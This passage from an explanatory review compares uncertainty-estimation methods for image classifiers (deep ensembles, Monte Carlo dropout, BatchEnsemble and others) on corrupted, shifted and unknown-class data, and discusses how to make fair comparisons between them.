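| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.152, 1.682 | 0.206 | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 0.230, 2.357 | 0.308 | 0.888 |

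Dropout is 0.5 points less accurate than the baseline on ordinary images and 2.0 points more accurate on corrupted ones. A developer who chose between the two by test accuracy would pick the baseline, which is less accurate and more overconfident under corruption. Dropout's lead on corrupted images is well outside the 95% intervals (±0.8 points for the baseline and ±0.2 for dropout). The difference on ordinary images is less certain because the intervals there just touch.

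However, the ordinary test set had some use here. Log loss ranks the four methods in the same order on ordinary and corrupted images (ensemble, dropout, BatchEnsemble, baseline). Calibration error also gives that order on both sets. Two unrelated rankings of four methods would match by chance only one time in 24. This is still thin evidence for choosing by log loss, because Ovadia and colleagues found that better calibration on ordinary images did not usually carry over to shifted ones. But it suggests that a developer should look at more than accuracy before deciding that the ordinary test set can't distinguish two networks.

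The baseline is 38.3 points less accurate on corrupted images than on ordinary ones, and the best alternative improves on its accuracy on corrupted images by only 2.0 points. None of these methods makes a network accurate on badly corrupted photographs.

The uncertainty-aware networks do more to improve confidence estimates, but even the ensemble, which has the lowest calibration error, has a large error of 0.206. Its average entropy of 0.59 nats implies that this error comes mainly from overconfidence. The ensemble's accuracy is 57.5%, so if it were underconfident by 20.6 points, its mean confidence would be about 37% and its average entropy would be at least 1.0 nats. Because it is mainly overconfident, its mean confidence could be as high as 78%. The baseline does worse, with a log loss of 2.545, which is higher than the 2.303 it would get by giving each of the ten classes a probability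 of 10%.

Dropout does no better than the baseline on house numbers, where its AUROC is within the baseline's margin of error. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, the ensemble accepts 20% of the house numbers, compared with 32% for both the baseline and dropout. So a method that helps with corrupted pictures of dogs may not help with pictures that contain no known class.

Zamyatin and colleagues trained the network without dropout and switched it on only for prediction, a case that Gal and Ghahramani's argument does not cover. The gain on corrupted images therefore cannot come from dropout training. It may come simply from averaging the predictions of several slightly damaged copies of one network.

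BatchEnsemble stays close to the baseline throughout. It has 11.2 million weights against the deep ensemble's 44.7 million, but it took 61 minutes to train, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for the baseline, because every member had to process every image. In a second version, which altered the filters themselves, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed more and its AUROC on house numbers rose to 0.911, but its accuracy on corrupted images fell to 52.1%, the lowest of any network.

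### Camera traps, satellites and text

Corruption software alters every picture in the same way, but the changes that come with new cameras or later satellite photographs vary from picture to picture. In 2023, Seligmann and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on six WILDS datasets. Three were image classification tasks for convolutional networks: animals at new camera traps, satellite photographs from later years, and microscope images of cells from new laboratory batches. For most of the single-network methods, they also trained an ensemble of networks that all used that method.

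On these three tasks, the ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than the single networks. Single networks with dropout or SWAG came close to an ordinary deep ensemble's accuracy on the camera traps, but not in general. Using SWAG or dropout inside the ensemble improved the results only slightly. For images from a new camera, using several convolutional networks seems to matter more than which approximate Bayesian method each one uses.

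The calibration results are more mixed. Averaging reduces confidence, which helps an overconfident network but can leave a well-calibrated one underconfident, as happened with ordinary photographs in the cow-and-camel example. Seligmann and colleagues saw this on the camera traps, where last-layer Laplace approximation was the best-calibrated single-network method and its ensemble was the most underconfident. They regard overconfidence as the worse fault in practice, which seems right when people use a network's confidence to decide whether to check its answer. But with an underconfident network, ecologists would have to check by hand many pictures that it had labelled correctly.

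A developer cannot predict an ensemble's calibration from that of its members. A single SWAG network was better calibrated than the baseline on the image tasks, but an ensemble of SWAG networks was more overconfident than an ordinary deep ensemble.

Ensembles gave no benefit on the two text tasks, spotting toxic comments and predicting the star ratings of reviews. Both tasks used DistilBERT, a pretrained transformer, and Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members reached the same solution because they all started from the same pretrained weights. This can't be the whole explanation, because the convolutional networks for the camera traps, satellite photographs and cells also started from shared pretrained weights, with only the last layers differing, and ensembling them worked. Short training doesn't explain it either, because the toxic-comment networks received 84,000 updates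 and the camera-trap networks 97,000. Something about the architecture or the tasks must also play a part, but the experiment used only one text architecture, so it doesn't show which.

Variational inference was the most accurate method on both text tasks, though it was no better calibrated than the baseline. On the cell images, most versions of it were significantly less accurate than the other methods. It also succeeded on MNIST and failed on ImageNet, so any general ranking of variational inference is hard to defend.

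### Uncertainty on faked faces from other sources

A method can lower a network's confidence on shifted images without lowering it on the ones the network misclassifies. Sharma, Ghasemigol and Motai (2026), in *Architecture-Adaptive Uncertainty Fusion for Deepfake Detection*, examined this by training networks of 11 architectures to detect faked faces. They used videos from FaceForensics++ for training and two other collections, CelebDF and DFDC, as the shifted data. For each picture, they combined five signals into one uncertainty score, including the variation between dropout passes, the network's temperature-scaled confidence, and the distance between the picture's features and those of the training pictures.

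A useful uncertainty score is higher when the network is wrong. The correlation between score and error averaged 0.44 on held-out FaceForensics++ images, 0.12 on CelebDF and −0.03 on DFDC. For seven of the 11 architectures, the correlation was negative on at least one outside dataset, so by this score they were more confident there when they were wrong than when they were right.

That finding is less serious than it sounds. The seven negative results on DFDC come from networks that labelled every picture as fake, so their only errors were the real faces. A negative correlation there means only that real faces got slightly lower uncertainty scores than fake ones. The correlations range from −0.149 to −0.006, and the weakest are hardly distinguishable from no relationship. On CelebDF, only two architectures had negative correlations, Swin-B at −0.084 and ConvNeXt-B at almost exactly zero.

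There is stronger evidence that the signals generally become less informative on shifted data. From FaceForensics++ to CelebDF, the correlation for temperature-scaled confidence alone fell from 0.30 to 0.05, and the correlation for variation between dropout passes fell from 0.24 to 0.05. Feature distance had the weakest correlation on familiar data, at 0.09, but its correlation rose to 0.16 on CelebDF and was only 0.01 on DFDC.

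Sharma and colleagues attribute the worst reversals to the global attention in transformers and hybrid networks. But they count ConvNeXt-B, which is purely convolutional, among the hybrids. They also found no relationship between an architecture's correlation on FaceForensics++ and its correlation on outside data (r = −0.016). With 11 architectures, only a correlation beyond about 0.6 would have been statistically significant, so they could have missed a moderate relationship.

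Sharma and colleagues tested ensembles only on FaceForensics++, so the study gives no evidence on how ensembles perform outside the training distribution. On that dataset, a deep ensemble's uncertainty had an average correlation of 0.436 with its errors, practically the same as the combined score's 0.438 and better than dropout's 0.355.

### Rejecting errors and unknown classes on ImageNet

The most recent large comparison, from November 2026, covers many more methods but has no corrupted images. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods and a baseline on ImageNet with ResNet-50, over three runs each, using *probly*, their software package with a benchmark. One task excludes the images on which the network is most uncertain and measures accuracy on the rest, averaged over all exclusion rates. The other two measure AUROC for detecting images of unknown classes, which are similar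 to ImageNet's classes in one task and clearly different in the other.

| Method | Accuracy with refusals | AUROC, similar unknown classes | AUROC, distant unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.912 | 0.751 | 0.761 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
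| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |

A credal wrapper keeps the range of probabilities that an ensemble's members give to each class instead of only their average. Deep deterministic uncertainty uses one network and measures how unusual an image's features are.

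Only the ensemble and a few other methods are better than the baseline at rejecting their own wrong predictions, and the ensemble leads by just 0.008. Its lead grows to 0.041 on unknown classes that differ greatly from the training classes, but almost disappears on similar ones. Dropout, BatchEnsemble, SNGP and the evidential network match or fall below the baseline on nearly every measure. Several methods designed to give better confidence estimates than a plain network therefore don't do so on the most widely used image collection, even when the images are uncorrupted.

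All the ImageNet networks started from the same published weights and trained for only 20 more epochs. This may have made the ensemble's members more alike than separately trained networks would be, so the results may understate what an ensemble can do.

Hofman and colleagues recommend deep deterministic uncertainty to developers who can use only one network. On CIFAR-10 the method beat the baseline on all three tasks, which justifies the recommendation there. On ImageNet it scored 0.681 on similar unknown classes, far below the baseline's 0.777, so the advice does not carry over to a hard problem with many classes.

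How disagreement is measured matters as much as the method. With the usual entropy measure, the ensemble's AUROC on distant unknown classes was 0.820. When Hofman and colleagues instead used a measure that is zero whenever all members choose the same class, the same ensemble scored about 0.758, below the baseline. Two research groups using different measures could therefore test the same networks on the same images and disagree about whether ensembling helps.

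### Would one larger network do as well?

An ensemble's advantage might come from its extra weights and training computation and have nothing to do with averaging.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the ensemble's good calibration was simply due to its size. On CIFAR-10, they doubled the number of filters in the baseline and dropout networks and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or strong corruption. They took this as a sign that size alone does not explain the ensemble's calibration. The control is useful, but the wider networks were still smaller than the ensemble. Doubling the filters in every layer multiplies the weights by about four, because each filter also has to cover twice as many channels, while the ensemble had ten times as many weights as the original network. Making a network wider is also only one way to use the extra resources.

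Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) made the strongest challenge in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asking whether an ensemble does better on shifted data than a single network that performs equally well on ordinary data. For CIFAR-10, they plotted ensembles from ten architectures alongside 137 single networks from Miller and colleagues' collection. For ImageNet, they used ensembles from three architectures and 78 single networks.

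The ensembles lay on the same line as the single networks. They were more accurate on shifted images than their members, but only by as much as their higher test accuracy would predict, so they had no effective robustness. Log loss and the Brier score gave the same result, though the relationship for log loss was less linear. Combining different architectures did not help, and neither did dropout or BatchEnsemble.

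An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected test set. A single wide residual network, WideResNet-18-4, had nearly the same score as the ensemble on each test set. The ensemble and the wide network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. Their image-by-image gains had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as Abe and colleagues would expect between two ensembles of equal quality.

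They also questioned the usual explanation of why ensembles become uncertain on shifted images. They split an ensemble's uncertainty into the members' average uncertainty and their disagreement, as in the earlier entropy example, but measured uncertainty as U = 1 − Σpₖ² instead of entropy. With this measure, the disagreement equals the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes.

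The variance between the ensemble members' predictions was higher on shifted images than on ordinary ones, as expected from the case for averaging. But when Abe and colleagues compared only images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the difference almost vanished. Members disagree more on shifted data mainly because it contains more images that each member is already uncertain about. Their disagreement is therefore not a separate sign that an image is unfamiliar, and the researchers advise caution in treating it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

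The ensemble's advantage is still real, since a developer who has one ResNet-18 and trains three more will get a better classifier on both ordinary and shifted images. Abe and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that it isn't always easy to train a single network that matches an ensemble. They find that the benefit on shifted data comes with better ordinary performance, and that a better single network would bring it too.

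The finding also has limits. The main results concern re-collected photographs and CINIC-10's downsized ImageNet images, which are milder shifts than the worst corruptions in the other experiments. All of the shifted images belong to known classes, so the finding does not apply to the ensemble's lead on house numbers and on distant unknown classes. For single networks, ordinary calibration error on unshifted images had little correlation with calibration error on shifted ones, so there was no trend against which to judge the ensembles.

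In Zamyatin and colleagues' results, the ensemble leads the baseline on the probit scale by 0.10 on ordinary images and by 0.04 on strongly corrupted ones, a slope of roughly 0.4. Baek and colleagues found slopes of 0.77 and 0.84 for re-collected CIFAR-10 images. If the line relating test accuracy to accuracy under severe corruption is anywhere near as steep, the ensemble's higher test accuracy more than accounts for its accuracy under corruption, in agreement with Abe and colleagues. Dropout fits Abe and colleagues' account less well. It is less accurate than the baseline on ordinary images but more accurate on corrupted ones, so it lies above any rising line through the baseline. This result comes from one architecture at one severity, and the effect is only 2 points, but it is the only case in these experiments where a method seems to gain accuracy on shifted images that test accuracy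 would not predict.

The benchmark from November 2026 offers some indirect support for the view that ensembles are mainly better predictors. In one experiment, Hofman and colleagues used each method to choose which CIFAR-10 images to label next. Ensembles did best, but most of their advantage did not come from how the images were chosen. An ensemble trained on randomly chosen images matched a single network trained on the images for which its predictions were least certain.

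### What a fair comparison must match

In the ResNet-18 experiment, the ensemble had 75 minutes of training and four passes per image, while the baseline had 15 minutes and one pass. A fair baseline would be the best single network that a developer can train in 75 minutes and run with the computation of four passes, whether by making it wider, making it deeper or training it for longer. Which resource to match depends on the user. For example, if a hospital can train for days but has little memory on the machine beside the scanner, the comparison should limit the number of weights.

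Comparisons should also recalibrate both networks in the same way, fitting a separate temperature for each on the same ordinary images. Ovadia and colleagues compared a temperature-scaled single network with an unscaled ensemble, and Zamyatin and colleagues scaled neither. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling removed more than half of the baseline's calibration disadvantage at the upper quartile, so when the baseline is unscaled, some of the improvement attributed to averaging could have come from temperature scaling alone.

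The networks being compared also need equal tuning and the same augmentation and starting weights. Ovadia and colleagues automatically tuned the settings of every method on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, so a badly chosen dropout rate may partly explain dropout's poor Brier score on ImageNet.

Repeated runs have to be independent. Abe and colleagues trained five networks per architecture and formed five ensembles of four by leaving out one network at a time. Any two of those ensembles share three members, so they vary less than separately trained ensembles would. Five independent ensembles would take 20 networks.

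Finally, researchers should use the same measure of uncertainty for every method, and report effective robustness alongside accuracy on shifted images.
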